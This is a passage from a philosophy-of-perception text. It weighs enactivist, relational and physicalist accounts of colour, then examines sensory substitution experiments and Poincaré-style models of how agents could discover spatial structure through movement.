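A and B differ physically, but the four-band animal's ability to tell them apart doesn't show that it is right about their colours and the three-band animal is wrong. An instrument with eight bands would separate surfaces that look identical to the four-band animal, and one with eighty would separate still more. If the finest discrimination decided the matter, two surfaces would match in colour only when they reflected identically at every wavelength, and hardly any match that an animal has ever seen would be genuine.

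We also cannot always rank animals from coarse to fine, because each of two animals may distinguish surfaces that the other cannot. Suppose a third surface reflects (0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1), and an animal reads bands 2, 3 and 4, so that its range is shifted from that of the animal that reads bands 1, 2 and 3, a little as a bee's is from a human's. The animal that reads bands 2, 3 and 4 cannot tell the third surface from A, but it can tell A from B. The animal that reads bands 1, 2 and 3 can tell the third surface from A, but not A from B.

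The statement "A and B match in colour" seems incomplete unless it specifies for which kind of animal. Matching in colour is therefore agent-relative. This does not settle what colours are, and both main theories in this dispute can accept the example.

### Neither in surfaces alone nor in heads alone

Galileo thought that colours reside only in consciousness and would vanish if all living creatures did. Byrne and Hilbert found much the same view in modern textbooks, including one in which the vision scientist Stephen Palmer calls colour a psychological property of visual experiences. Philosophers call this view subjectivism, while objectivists hold that colour is in the object. In *Ways of coloring*, Thompson, Palacios and Varela (1992) linked objectivism with computational models of vision, because researchers who build these models ask how a visual system can recover properties that surfaces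 already have. They linked subjectivism with research that measures sensations or studies nerve cells.

Thompson and colleagues thought that comparing species showed what was wrong with both views. They wanted an "experientialist" explanation of colour, one that accounts for colours as animals experience them. Part of their case against objectivism concerned how hues are related. Every orange looks both reddish and yellowish, so researchers call orange a binary hue. One shade of red looks neither yellowish nor bluish, so researchers call it a unique hue. A surface's reflectance is the proportion of light it reflects at each wavelength. The reflectances of orange things are not, in any obvious sense, mixtures of the reflectances of red and yellow things. If being a mixture of red and yellow is part of being orange, a list of reflectances seems to leave that out.

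Thompson and colleagues also required their explanation to be "ecological", unlike subjectivism. Animals use colour to find food, signal to mates and detect predators, and their receptors suit the places where they live. Some fish seem to use colour vision to make objects stand out against the light in the water, rather than to identify surfaces. Someone who studied only the fish's nervous system would miss what this vision is for. Thompson and colleagues proposed treating seeing as the guidance of activity "in an environment that is determined largely by that very activity".

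Thompson developed the idea into a theory of colour in his 1995 book *Colour Vision*. He holds that colours are relational properties, like being an aunt. In his view, a surface has a colour because it is disposed to affect certain perceivers in certain conditions, and the relevant perceivers and conditions vary from species to species. So A and B have the same colour in relation to the three-band animal and different colours in relation to the four-band animal, and there is no further question of whether their colours really match. Thompson adds that the perceiver must be an exploring animal, and that what it perceives must be an environment rather than a neutral material universe.

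In 2025 Thompson restated the theory in sensorimotor terms. In this version, animals bring forth colours because their sensorimotor capacities partly constitute those colours. As evidence, he cites the wide range of "incommensurable" colour worlds across species. He presumably means that no common scale contains all these worlds, as suggested by animals that detect different sets of three wavelength bands.

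### Colours as types of reflectance

Byrne and Hilbert accept that species differ in this way but still hold that colours are physical properties. They start from the fact that a tomato looks much the same red in a sunny garden as in a kitchen, although the light reaching the eye is quite different. If people often see colours correctly, a colour must be a property that a surface keeps when the light changes, such as its reflectance.

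A colour cannot be a single reflectance, though, because surfaces with very different reflectances can look exactly alike under a given light. Byrne and Hilbert therefore identify each colour with a type, or set, of reflectances. (Their full definition also covers light that an object emits or lets through, so traffic lights and glasses of beer have colours too.) In the four-band example, A and B both belong to the type "0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 in the first three bands, whatever the fourth", but they belong to different types once the fourth band counts. Every surface belongs to infinitely many such types, and each kind of colour vision picks out some of them, which is the selecting reading of enactment applied to colour. Goldfish and humans therefore see the same object as having different colours, and both can be right.

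Byrne and Hilbert admit that a physicist would have no reason to group reflectances the way human vision does. But they point out that a ruby would have had the same type of reflectance even if humans had never evolved. Similarly, someone who sorts planks by whether they are wider than her hand uses a standard that nobody else cares about, but the planks had their widths before she picked them up. Byrne and Hilbert accuse their opponents of confusing colour with the conditions for detecting it. A thermostat can't detect that a room is below 65°F unless someone has set its dial correctly, but the room's temperature doesn't depend on the dial.

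Their answer about orange is that visual experience represents a surface as having certain proportions of four quantities, one each for red, yellow, green and blue. An orange surface might look 60 per cent red and 40 per cent yellow, while another surface might look 100 per cent green. Each quantity is physical. Roughly, a surface has some of the red quantity if, under light with equal energy at every wavelength, the light it reflects would excite the long-wavelength cones more than the middle-wavelength ones. It has some of the green quantity if the reverse is true. This explains why no shade is both reddish and greenish.

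Enactivists can point out that this definition mentions human cones. That isn't decisive, because a physicist could list the cones' sensitivity curves as numbers without mentioning eyes. But only an interest in human vision would give anyone a reason to choose those numbers. A surface's own properties determine whether it belongs to a given set of reflectances, but the set counts as a colour because of the perceiver. Physicalists take the colour to be the set, while enactivists take the grouping to be part of what a colour is. On this point they disagree less about how colour vision works than about what the word "colour" should refer to.

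Differences among people are a more serious problem for physicalism. Byrne and Hilbert cite a study of 50 people with normal colour vision, in which the wavelength that looked uniquely green, neither bluish nor yellowish, varied from 490 to 520 nanometres. A shift of 15 nanometres from unique green is enough to make a light look distinctly bluish or yellowish. Byrne and Hilbert assume that a surface doesn't have many shades at once, so they conclude that many people misperceive exact shades, though correctly seeing green things as green.

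It is odd that, on Byrne and Hilbert's view, a goldfish and a human can both be right about a surface's colour when two humans who see it differently cannot. If goldfish and human eyes can pick out different types of reflectance, two humans' eyes could presumably pick out slightly different types too. Byrne and Hilbert concede that there is no independent test of who sees a shade correctly, but reply that a fact can exist even if nobody can establish it. Professor Plum may have been murdered, for example, even though no suspect is clearly guilty. That is true, but a body is evidence that there is a murderer to find, and there is no comparable evidence that one person sees the shade correctly. On the relational theory there is nothing to find out, since the same surface is unique green for one person and slightly bluish for another.

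The relational theory has more trouble explaining errors in colour perception. White paper under a red lamp looks red, and most people would call that an illusion. To agree with them, a relationalist has to exclude the red lamp from the conditions that determine the paper's colour. Byrne and Hilbert complain that Thompson says too little about how to choose the relevant perceivers and conditions, and without such a choice every appearance of colour would be correct for somebody.

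Byrne and Hilbert are also unimpressed by the word "ecological", which Thompson illustrates mainly with the possibility that three-cone vision in primates evolved together with the colours of fruits. Seeing the fruit helps monkeys find food, and the monkeys disperse its seeds. Byrne and Hilbert imagine a car company that designs its cupholders to fit a coffee company's cups. The coffee company then adjusts its cups to fit the cupholders more snugly, and so on for several generations. Nobody would conclude from this that a cup's shape is not physical. If primates and fruits did evolve together, primates helped bring coloured fruit into existence. That would be a case of physically making an environment, but it would leave open what the fruit's colour is.

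Byrne and Hilbert think Thompson's theory, without its ecological part, looks much like the old view that colours are dispositions to produce experiences. A tomato in a closed refrigerator is still disposed to look red to people, so on that view its colour would be agent-relative without being enacted, like the grass stalk's capacity to bear a sleeping bee. The four-band example has the same limitation because nothing in it moves or acts. A fixed camera with four filters would distinguish A from B as well as any animal could.

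An enactivist can answer that the difference between A and B doesn't matter to the camera, whereas an animal uses it to find fruit or avoid a snake. On this view, surfaces are coloured only for agents that make sense of their surroundings. That may be right, but the argument then depends on the enactivist account of sense-making, and the variety of eyes across species adds little support.

The enactivist has a better objection, based on the fish that use colour vision to detect contrast. Byrne and Hilbert say that an animal whose visual system doesn't represent types of reflectance has no colour vision in the sense that concerns them, even if it passes the usual test. They still count bees, many birds and many shallow-water fish as having colour vision. But excluding animals that don't represent reflectance makes it hard for any animal to be a counterexample to their theory.

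### A sensorimotor model of colour

On the sensorimotor theory, seeing a surface as red involves knowing how the light from it would change if it or the viewer moved, or if the lighting changed. In *Color naming, unique hues, and hue cancellation predicted from singularities*, Philipona and O'Regan (2006) turned this idea into a calculation to explain why people treat red and blue, but not yellowish green, as elementary colours. They looked for the reason in light, surfaces and receptors rather than in the nerve pathways behind the eye.

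The calculation compares the light that falls on a surface with the light it reflects. Let *u* be the responses that the incoming light would produce in the three types of human cone, and *v* the responses to the reflected light. Philipona and O'Regan found that each surface has its own 3 × 3 matrix *A*, which describes how it changes the light that reaches it. The equation *v* = *Au* holds almost exactly across natural lights, with an error of at most about 1.5 per cent of the total variance.

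With three separate bands, this matrix contains only the surface's three reflectances. Surface A multiplies the incoming signals by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, so if the incoming light varies in three independent ways, the reflected light does too. But a surface with reflectances (0.9, 0.02, 0.02) reflects light almost entirely in the first band, so on a graph with one axis for each receptor, its reflected signals lie close to a line. Those of a surface with reflectances (0.9, 0.8, 0.02) lie close to a plane. A matrix is called singular if it flattens three dimensions into two or one, and the matrices for these two surfaces are nearly singular.

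To measure how close a surface comes to being singular, Philipona and O'Regan ranked the matrix's three eigenvalues by size. In the simplified case, these are the three reflectances. They divided the largest by the middle one and the middle one by the smallest, and took the greater result as the singularity index. Surface A scores about 1.7, while the two nearly singular surfaces score 45 and 40. A surface that reflects all three bands equally scores 1.

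They then calculated the index for 320 chips from the Munsell system, a standard set of colour samples. The peaks fell near typical red, yellow, green and blue. For the World Color Survey, researchers had shown the same chips, along with ten black, white and grey ones, to people in 110 nonindustrialised societies and asked them to choose the best example of each basic colour word in their language. The most singular chips were almost the same as the most popular choices. Under certain assumptions, the model also predicted the unique hues. On the sensorimotor interpretation, the light from these surfaces changes in simpler ways when someone tilts them or carries them from shade into sunlight, which makes their colours good reference points for naming.

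Johnson and Wright, in *Reply to Philipona and O'Regan*, objected that the index was mathematically and empirically faulty and that parts of the comparison with the survey needed quantitative analysis. Witzel, Cinotti and O'Regan (2015), in *What determines the relationship between color naming, unique hues, and sensory singularities*, later put a number on the match. The correlation between a chip's singularity and how often people chose it was 0.64, which means that singularity accounted for 41 per cent of the variance in choices. They then varied the lights and the chips to see what the match depended on:

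| Lights and surfaces, with human cones | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|
| Natural light, most saturated chips | 0.64 |
| Fluorescent lights | 0.64 |
| Lights with random smooth spectra | 0.57 |
| Single-wavelength lights from the whole spectrum | 0.58 |
| Single-wavelength lights from the short end only | −0.01 |
| Natural light, chips of more even saturation | 0.15 |

The type of light hardly mattered, provided that it covered the whole visible spectrum. Witzel and colleagues also replaced the human cones with artificial sensors, some of which didn't overlap at all, while others overlapped heavily or responded in steps or waves. The resulting patterns of singularity had correlations of 0.84 to 0.96 with the original. Only sensors concentrated towards one end of the spectrum destroyed the pattern, with correlations between −0.26 and 0.25. This hints that bees, whose receptors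 cover a different range from ours, might have different special surfaces, although the study did not model them.

The choice of chips mattered far more, because the Munsell system includes especially strong samples of typical red, yellow, green and blue, and stronger colours tend to be more singular. Adjusting statistically for saturation reduced the correlation between singularity and people's choices only to 0.54. But when Witzel and colleagues replaced the stronger chips with paler ones to make saturation more even, the correlation fell to 0.15, or 2 per cent of the variance. This result may slightly understate how well the model predicts people's choices, since people rarely choose pale chips as the best examples of a colour and the survey's participants chose from the stronger set.

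Witzel, Maule and Franklin (2019), in *Red, yellow, green, and blue are not particularly colorful*, tested whether these four hues are more colourful than others, which would mean that the strong chips reflect something real about vision. They estimated how many just noticeable steps separate grey from the most saturated visible version of each hue, and found that many intermediate hues had more steps than the four supposedly special ones. They concluded that earlier evidence for the special status of these colours reflected the choice of chips. Witzel and Gegenfurtner (2018), in *Are red, yellow, green, and blue perceptual categories?*, found that people were no more consistent in picking out unique hues than binary ones, but still thought that some unique hues might arise early in the visual system's processing of colour.

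These results are strong evidence against singularity as the explanation of colour names. They are weaker evidence against the basic sensorimotor idea, because every surface still changes the light in its own way, whatever people call its colour. But even if singularity had fully explained colour names, it would have done little to support enactivism. Philipona and O'Regan's matrix is the same whether a person carries a tomato into the sunlight or sits still while someone else changes the lamp. It also stays almost constant as the light changes, as Byrne and Hilbert require of a colour, so they could treat surfaces with the same matrix as sharing a type of reflectance.

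### From colour to shape

A realist could compromise with enactivists by accepting that colour depends on the perceiver while holding that shape does not. This compromise draws on the seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke, who counted shape, size, motion and solidity as primary qualities, the basic properties that explain how material things behave. Secondary qualities, which include colour on the usual reading of Locke, are powers that objects have, because of their primary qualities, to affect perceivers.

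Thompson rejects the compromise. In his view, shapes, regions and boundaries are relational too, because the regions and boundaries a perceiver encounters depend on how its activity divides up the environment. Byrne and Hilbert also reject the compromise, but they object to treating colour as relational. Green things are disposed to look green, they say, but square things are also disposed to look square, and nobody concludes that being square is a disposition to look square. They challenge anyone who includes perceivers in an account of colour to explain why an account of shape shouldn't include them too. They call this Berkeley's Challenge, after the eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley.

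Thompson's extension is right that differences in colour vision affect where one thing stops and another starts, as the four-band example shows. Suppose someone paints a disc of surface B on a background of surface A. The four-band animal sees a disc and can follow its edge, while the three-band animal sees one unbroken surface. Similarly, a petal that is a single patch to a person may be several to a bee. An animal's enacted environment therefore contains only some of the boundaries that a physicist could find.

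It doesn't follow that the disc owes its roundness to the animal that sees it. The region that reflects 0.8 of the light in band 4 is round, and someone who could see only three bands would trace the same circle with a suitable detector. Similarly, people decided which stars belong to the Great Bear, and it has that outline only from roughly where we are, but the stars' positions don't depend on how anyone looks at them.

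Shape also differs from colour in ways that help to meet Berkeley's Challenge. Byrne and Hilbert themselves observe that colour is available only to sight and plays little part in any science except the study of animal behaviour, while shape has many other effects by which we can check what we see. For example, a square peg jams in a round hole even in the dark. The sets of reflectances that people call green are of interest only because of eyes like ours, but whether an object is square or round affects how it fits and rolls. On this evidence, a version of Locke's distinction survives that does not require colour to be in the mind. It gives us reason to mention perceivers when explaining why certain surfaces share a colour, but not when explaining why certain blocks share a shape.

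Mistakes about shape and position also suggest that these properties don't depend on the perceiver in the way colour does. In a fairly common condition called aniseikonia, the images in the two eyes differ in size or shape, and people who have it misjudge whether a surface directly faces them. If the slant of a surface were only a pattern in how someone interacts with it, it is unclear what they would be getting wrong. An enactivist could say that what they see conflicts with what they find when they reach out or use a ruler, and that measuring is an activity too. That is a reasonable account of how people discover the mistake, but it doesn't explain why creatures with very different bodies have to agree on so much. A bird, a bee and a blind person with a cane must all go round the same corner of a wall, though they share no way of sorting colours.

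Thompson could reply that a corner has a position only in space, and that perceivers also have to bring forth the space they perceive.

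## Distance through a single light sensor: how space arises from movement

It is hard to study how people come to perceive space, because anyone old enough to describe what they perceive has been perceiving space for years. Sensory substitution devices partly solve this problem. They take information that people normally get through one sense and deliver it through another, so an adult can learn an unfamiliar way of perceiving and describe the change as it happens.

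In the late 1960s, the American neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues built such a device for blind people. It converted the picture from a video camera into a pattern of touch on the user's back, using 400 small stimulators in a 20 by 20 grid. Lenay and Steiner, in *Beyond the internalism/externalism debate*, report two main results from the first trials. While the camera stood still on a table, users could distinguish very little and felt the stimulation on their skin. When they moved the camera themselves, they became remarkably good at recognising shapes, and after 10 to 15 hours of practice they perceived objects at a distance in front of them. They could still feel the stimulators, which sometimes irritated them, but they now clearly distinguished this feeling from the object. Bach-y-Rita's team wrote in 1969 that the information "seems to come from in front of the camera"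 (quoted in *Sensory Substitution is Substitution*). Psychologists call this shift distal attribution.

Early enthusiasts said that users of the device could see with their skin. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports growing agreement that the experience is something new or a mixture of several senses, rather than simply touch or sight. So such a device can apparently let people perceive objects out in space without giving them sight.

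Enactivists emphasize the difference that moving the camera made. But a still camera pointed at a still scene also gives an unchanging pattern, so we can't tell from this comparison alone whether users needed to move or only needed their input to vary.

### One photocell and one vibrator

Neighbouring points of the grid on the user's back corresponded to neighbouring parts of the picture, so the input already had a two-dimensional layout before the user moved. Charles Lenay's group at the University of Technology of Compiègne, in France, removed this layout by reducing the device to a single photocell on the user's finger and a single vibrator. The vibrator turns on when enough light enters a cone of about 20° in front of the photocell, and otherwise stays off. At any moment the user receives one bit of information, which has no position or shape.

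Participants had to locate a small light in the dark. After moving their arm and hand freely for several minutes, they could indicate its direction and approximate distance. Blind people and blindfolded sighted people did about equally well. Other researchers later repeated the experiment in the United States and England.

Geometry explains how this is possible. Suppose that the light is straight ahead of the user's shoulder and that the arm moves only horizontally. Let *L* be the distance from the shoulder to the light and *b* the length of the arm. Let *α* be the angle of the arm, counted so that 90° is straight ahead, and *β* the turn of the wrist away from the line of the arm, so that a straight wrist is 0°. Whenever the finger points at the light,

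*L* = *b*(sin *α* − cos *α* tan(*α* + *β*)).

With the arm straight ahead and the wrist straight, the finger points at the light however far away it is, so this contact gives the direction but not the distance. If the user then swings the arm, which is 0.6 m long, to 60°, the wrist is 0.3 m off to one side and the hand has to turn back to find the light again. It must turn about 62° for a light 1 m away, but only about 37° for one 3 m away. Putting 62° into the formula as *β* gives *α* + *β* = 122°, whose tangent is about −1.6, so *L* = 0.6 × (0.866 + 0.5 × 1.6), which is 1 m. A surveyor measures the distance to a church tower across a river in the same way, by taking bearings from both ends of a baseline.

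In principle, then, one further contact is enough. In practice, Lenay and Steiner found that one or two contacts were not. People have only a rough sense of how their joints are bent, especially when they keep still, and they don't know exactly how the photocell sits on the finger or how wide its cone is. Small errors matter a great deal for distant lights, as one can see by working out what distance a user would arrive at with the arm at 60° and the wrist angle wrong by 5°:

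| True distance | Correct wrist turn | Distance implied by a turn 5° too small | Distance implied by a turn 5° too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 62° | 1.1 m | 0.9 m |
| 3 m | 37° | 9.6 m | 1.9 m |
| 10 m | 32° | none, as the two lines of sight never meet | 3.0 m |

Users dealt with this by moving constantly. Lenay and Steiner often observed them sweeping the arm slowly while flicking the wrist quickly from side to side, reversing the flick each time the vibrator came on. This keeps the hand centred on the light. As the arm sweeps, the centre of the flicking drifts, faster for a near light than for a far one. The user follows the same rule in both cases, but the resulting relation between arm and wrist differs. Lenay and Steiner identify the perceived position with this relation, which is a sensorimotor contingency in O'Regan and Noë's sense.

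### From perceiving a distance to constituting space

Lenay and Steiner go further and conclude that the user's activity constitutes both the light's position and the space in which it has that position. James Gibson, who introduced affordances, would have seen no need for the claim about space. He thought that animals perceive the layout of their surroundings and that "the concept of space has nothing to do with perception". Lenay and Steiner reply that people do experience the gap between themselves and a thing, as a range of places where the thing might have been and movements they might have made to reach it. They quote Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, who wrote that he saw the air between the two edges of a hollow when he looked from one to the other.

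They support the claim with a first-person description of a session. At first the user rocks, waves and shakes a wrist in the dark, and the vibrator comes on now and then for no obvious reason. The user experiences only a sequence of events in time. Once the user can make the vibration come and go at will, several things change almost together. The light seems to be out in front, and the user's attention leaves the vibrator. Attending to it again can easily make the user lose the light. The user seems to perceive from a point at the tip of the index finger, and stretching and shaking now feel like moving that viewpoint relative to the light. If the user holds still, the perception fades.

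If the arm and hand are locked in a straight line, or if only the wrist is free to turn, the user can find the light's direction but not its distance. Lenay and Steiner take this to show that people bring forth depth by advancing into it. The result is good evidence that users depend on the relation between arm and wrist to find distance, but a realist would have predicted it too, because a straight arm finds a light straight ahead at 90° whether the light is one metre away or thirty.

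The whole experiment also has an internalist reading, on which what people perceive depends only on what goes on inside the body, usually in the brain. The user's nervous system registers the joint angles and the times when the vibrator comes on, works out the law that connects them, and represents a light one metre away. Moving the arm supplies the data. Lenay and Steiner object that this would require immediate and fairly precise internal information about the arm's movements, as well as an inner representation of the whole space in which the light could have been somewhere else. Their objection about precision is not strong, because a user who kept moving would give the brain many rough readings to average.

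Lenay and Steiner also concede that experience may never change without some change in the brain. They claim only that the brain is one necessary part of a process that includes the moving arm and the device. The philosophers Ned Block and Jesse Prinz give the internalist reply that if the brain differs whenever experience does, behaviour may affect perception only through the traces it leaves in the brain. The photocell results fit either account, so finding out whether movement is part of perceiving or only a cause of it requires subjects who cannot move.

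Another reply depends on what Lenay and Steiner mean by "constitute". On the scale of contextual, enabling and constitutive factors, a constitutive factor is part of what a phenomenon is. Lenay and Steiner use the word in Husserl's sense, for the process by which something comes to have the meaning of an objective thing for the person who experiences it. In that sense, photocell users very plausibly do constitute a space, since they at first feel only a string of vibrations and later perceive a light in a place. But the light may still have been there all along. The experimenter had put it there, and if it had been 3 m away, nothing the user did could have made 62° the correct turn of the wrist with the arm at 60°.

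Lenay and Steiner foresee this objection. They reply that the experimenter's space is also a space of perception, constituted by the experimenter's own movements and made more exact with instruments, writing and geometry. They conclude that no objective space is prior to the space of lived experience. Nobody has ever measured a distance without a body or an instrument, but this doesn't show that distances depend on the people who measure them, any more than the age of a rock depends on the geologist who dates it.

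The account may seem circular because it relies on the length of the user's arm, and length seems to presuppose space. Lenay and Steiner answer that users begin with a capacity to act, not with a known arm length. One can also rearrange the formula to give *b* in terms of *L*, since the angles determine only the ratio *L*/*b*, the distance in arm lengths. Someone with a 0.6 m arm and a light 1 m away would make exactly the same movements as someone with a 1.2 m arm and a light 2 m away.

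Distance in arm lengths depends on the agent, so a lamp just out of a child's reach may be well within a parent's. But this relation holds whether or not anyone acts, as does the stalk's capacity to bear a sleeping bee.

### Whether users perceive the light or work out where it is

Lenay's subjects knew they were looking for a light, so they might have learned to deduce its position from the vibrations, as a radar operator reads a screen, without perceiving anything at a distance. In *Distance perception in visual-to-tactile sensory substitution*, Siegle and Warren (2007) treated it as an open question whether users of such devices perceive distant objects or infer their presence from what they feel on the skin.

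In 1986, William Epstein, Bach-y-Rita and colleagues gave blindfolded people a head-mounted camera that controlled vibrations on one finger, without telling them what the device did. The participants noticed that their movements changed the vibrations, but never concluded that the vibrations came from objects at a distance. In *There is something out there*, Auvray, Hanneton and colleagues (2005) suspected that the explanations offered to those participants had been too crude. They ran a similar experiment that separated three things people might realise: that their movements affect the stimulation, that an object causes it, and that the object has a position among other possible positions.

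Auvray and colleagues hid a small camera on top of the headphones of 60 blindfolded students. For most of the students, the camera turned the image of a glowing object into sound. A control group of 12 instead heard recordings from earlier participants, which were unrelated to their own movements. After 20 minutes of moving about, everyone rated seven explanations of the sounds from 0 to 10. The students whose movements affected the sounds gave the true explanation an average of 5.2, but gave 6.4 to the idea that sensors on the head and hand turned their positions directly into sound. Auvray and colleagues also combined the ratings into three indices from −10 to 10, for how far the students had realised that the sounds involved a link with their movements, a space and an object. The average was 3.9 for the link, but only 1.4 for space and 0.4 for an object. The control group averaged −4.3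 for the link, so the other students had clearly detected a real one.

The students then repeated the session while also moving a sheet of cardboard up and down in front of their faces, which interrupted the sound. The true explanation's score rose to 7.3, and it became the favourite. Auvray and colleagues suggest that if something can come between you and the source of a sound, you can infer that the source is some distance away. Every group used the cardboard second, so the extra practice may account for some of the improvement.

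These results challenge the view that mastering a link between movement and sensation is enough for people to perceive a space, because the students grasped the link long before they were confident that anything was out there. A sensorimotor theorist can answer that the students had mastered only some of the relevant contingencies, which include the rule that a distant object is hidden when something gets in the way. That reply is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test, because the theorist can explain any failure by saying that the person had not yet mastered enough contingencies. The ratings also measured which explanation people found believable, and someone could believe in a hidden camera without hearing anything as being out in front of them.

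Conversely, people may be able to act successfully in space through a device without experiencing its signals as things at a distance. *The Unfolding Space Glove* describes a glove that turns three-dimensional images into vibrations. People could learn to navigate with it, but none of their remarks specifically indicated distal attribution, although some suggested it was beginning. So pointing correctly at a light does not by itself show that a photocell user experiences the light as being at a distance.

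Another approach is to test whether a skill carries over to new conditions. Siegle and Warren included such tests in their design. *Specificity and flexibility in sensory substitution* (Jacobs, 2026) used one with a glove that vibrates when a finger points towards an object, and vibrates more strongly the closer the finger is. Fifty-eight people practised reaching and grasping with vibration either on the index finger alone or on the index finger and thumb. Each group improved substantially in the condition it had practised and in the one it had not. Jacobs concludes that the two kinds of training improve the same functional system. The result counts against the idea that people memorise what to do for each pattern of vibration. It doesn't rule out reasoning, since a person who had worked out that stronger means closer could apply the rule with either arrangement.

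Perceiving and inferring may not be mutually exclusive. *Bodily Action and Distal Attribution in Sensory Substitution* (Briscoe, 2015) treats distal attribution as a problem of causal inference that the perceptual system solves, rather than the person. A user could then experience a light as simply out there, as Lenay and Steiner describe, even though an unconscious process had inferred this from the evidence. The effect of the cardboard fits this account well, because blocking a signal provides good evidence about where it comes from.

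### A belt that signals north

Most of these experiments last minutes or hours, and devices that take a lot of concentration may never stop feeling like instruments. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that people with sensory impairments hardly use sensory substitution devices, because of poor design or the mental effort they take. Researchers have asked people to wear one device, a belt, for weeks, which gives a better idea of what long practice can do.

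The feelSpace belt vibrates on whichever side of the waist faces magnetic north. When a wearer facing north turns right, the vibration moves to the left. The belt adds a sensorimotor contingency that people don't normally have, instead of replacing a lost sense. *The experience of new sensorimotor contingencies by sensory augmentation* reports that people who trained with it for seven weeks came to experience the vibration as a kind of spatial information. In *Learning New Sensorimotor Contingencies* (2016), one wearer reported in the first week that each place had an extra piece of information, but that the pieces did not yet connect into a whole. By the sixth week, another reported that "Space is getting wider and deeper", because landmarks out of sight had become part of it. Brain scans suggested that training involved sensory areas, higher motor areas and areas used in navigation.

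Schmidt, König and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Spatial Knowledge Acquisition through Sensory Augmentation*, tested whether the belt affects what people can do. They trained 27 people with it for six weeks and then had them explore a realistic virtual environment. The wearers learned compass directions and the overall layout better than 26 people who had no belt, and routes somewhat better. Wearers differed widely from one another. The comparison group also had no training, so part of the advantage might come from six weeks of paying attention to where things are.

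The most recent of these studies, *The Three Stages of Learning to Master a Sensory Augmentation Device* (2024), examines the learning process through questionnaires that 27 wearers filled in over six weeks. At first, using the signal was tiring and took effort, but it also made them more aware of their surroundings. Later they learned in more detail where objects and places were in relation to themselves. In the last stage they used the signal automatically, as part of how they already perceived things. This suggests that at least some people progress from interpreting a device's signal to perceiving with it, though the evidence is self-reported.

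The wearers' enacted environment seems to have changed in a way that mattered to them, since they could now feel the direction of places they couldn't see. But the belt worked only because north was already in the same direction for everybody, including the comparison group. It let the wearers sense a physical feature of their surroundings that they couldn't sense before, much as a fourth type of cone lets a bird tell more surfaces apart. This fits the selecting reading at least as well as the constituting one.

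### Space as the changes one can undo

Photocell users and belt wearers knew about space before they put on a device. In the early twentieth century, the French mathematician Henri Poincaré asked how a creature with only its sensations could arrive at the idea of space. Terekhov and O'Regan (2016), in *Space as an Invention of Active Agents*, explain his answer with a red ball. If the ball moves a metre away from you, its image on your retina changes, and you can restore the old image by walking a metre towards the ball. If the ball turns blue, walking won't make it look red again. Poincaré called changes of the first kind compensable and thought we learn about space through them. On this view, space is the system of changes that an agent can undo by moving.

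The changes form a system because they combine. A step forward followed by a step to the left equals one diagonal displacement, and every displacement has an opposite that cancels it. Mathematicians call a set of transformations with this structure a group, and if the transformations also vary smoothly, a Lie group. *Discovering space* (Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues, 2018) uses this idea to explain familiar features of space. Space seems independent of its contents because the same walk compensates for a metre's displacement whether a ball or a chair has moved. It seems to contain us as well as objects because our movement and theirs can produce the same change in what we sense.

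Poincaré noticed that his definition might be circular. If undoing a change means moving, and moving means changing one's place, then the definition already relies on the idea of space. He therefore started from the sensations that accompany an agent's own actions, which the agent could have without knowing that the actions were movements. Lenay and Steiner think this leads back to internalism, in which a brain compares a list of muscular sensations with a list of outer ones and builds an inner space from them. They would keep the group but say that it consists of the actions themselves. Poincaré's version has the advantage of being programmable.

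### A rat that finds six dimensions of movement

The paper *Is there something out there?* presented a procedure by which a simulated organism could work out how many dimensions its space had without knowing how its senses or muscles were connected. In a later paper from 2003, *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors*, the vision researchers David Philipona and Kevin O'Regan and two colleagues applied a more robust procedure to the head of a simulated rat and also identified the movements involved.

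The rat has 40 light-sensitive cells in each eye, two ears and eight whiskers, which together produce 90 signals. Sixteen controls move it. Six set the position and orientation of the head, and each eye has five more, three for the direction of gaze and two for the opening of the pupil and eyelids. The rat's surroundings consist of nine light sources that can move independently. The algorithm that acts as the brain is given none of this information. It sends out 300 numbers and receives 300, and each set is randomly mixed so that no number corresponds to a single muscle or sensor.

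A simpler creature shows how the method works. Suppose it can slide sideways along a wall and widen its pupil, and that two lamps can each slide along the opposite wall. The creature can produce two independent kinds of change in its sensory input, and so can the lamps. Together they can produce only three, because the creature sliding left has the same effect as both lamps sliding equally far to the right. The overlap is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, so this creature's space has one dimension. Widening the pupil is not in the overlap, because no movement of the lamps has the same effect.

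For the rat, the procedure has three steps:

1. Keep the lights still, vary the commands and count the independent ways in which the input changes. There are 14 and not 16, because in each eye the pupil and the eyelids both simply alter the amount of light that gets in.
2. Keep the commands fixed while the lights move, and count again. There are 27, because each of nine lights can move in three directions.
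3. Put both sets of changes together. If they were entirely separate, there would be 14 + 27 = 41 independent kinds, but there are only 35.

So 14 + 27 − 35 = 6 kinds of change belong to both sets, and either the rat or the lights could produce them. These are the changes caused by moving the whole head rigidly, since shifting or turning the head one way has the same effect on every sensor as shifting or turning all the lights the other way. Moving a single eye isn't among them, because it leaves the other eye, the ears and the whiskers as they were. A rigid body in three-dimensional space can move in six independent ways, three translations and three rotations.

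The algorithm could also work out which commands produce these six changes. Random commands moved the rat's head, eyes and eyelids without coordination, whereas the commands the algorithm found moved the head as a unit. Each of these commands still mixed translation with rotation, and the algorithm could not yet separate the two. To do so, it would have to compare the results of making the same movements in different orders. Two sideways shifts lead to the same place in either order, but turning and then stepping forward leads somewhere different from stepping forward and then turning. Philipona and colleagues were only beginning to work on this, so they could tell that three of the six changes were translations, but the rat could not.

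### Discovery or invention

One of the mathematical results behind the simulation counts against the idea that the rat brings forth a space, even though it starts with meaningless numbers and ends with the structure of three-dimensional movement. The sensory input *φ*(*M*, *E*) results from motor commands *M* when the environment is in state *E*. Some transformations *f* of commands and environment together leave the input exactly as it was, so that *φ*(*f*(*M*, *E*)) = *φ*(*M*, *E*). Moving the head and all the lights by the same amount is one example. If an engineer replaces the sensors with others that respond quite differently but lose no information, the new input is *h*(*φ*(*M*, *E*)), where *h* is some reversible recoding, and exactly the same transformations leave it unchanged. Philipona and colleagues proved that these transformations are the only part of the relation between commands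 and input that doesn't depend on how the sensors encode things.

Animals with different colour receptors disagree about which surfaces match, but two rats with quite different senses should both arrive at six, as long as each can register every small movement of the lights. In this simulation, they would agree because the programmers wrote equations for a Euclidean world. Philipona and colleagues say that the algorithm uncovered the properties of a space "implicit in the equations", so the structure the rat discovered was there before it moved.

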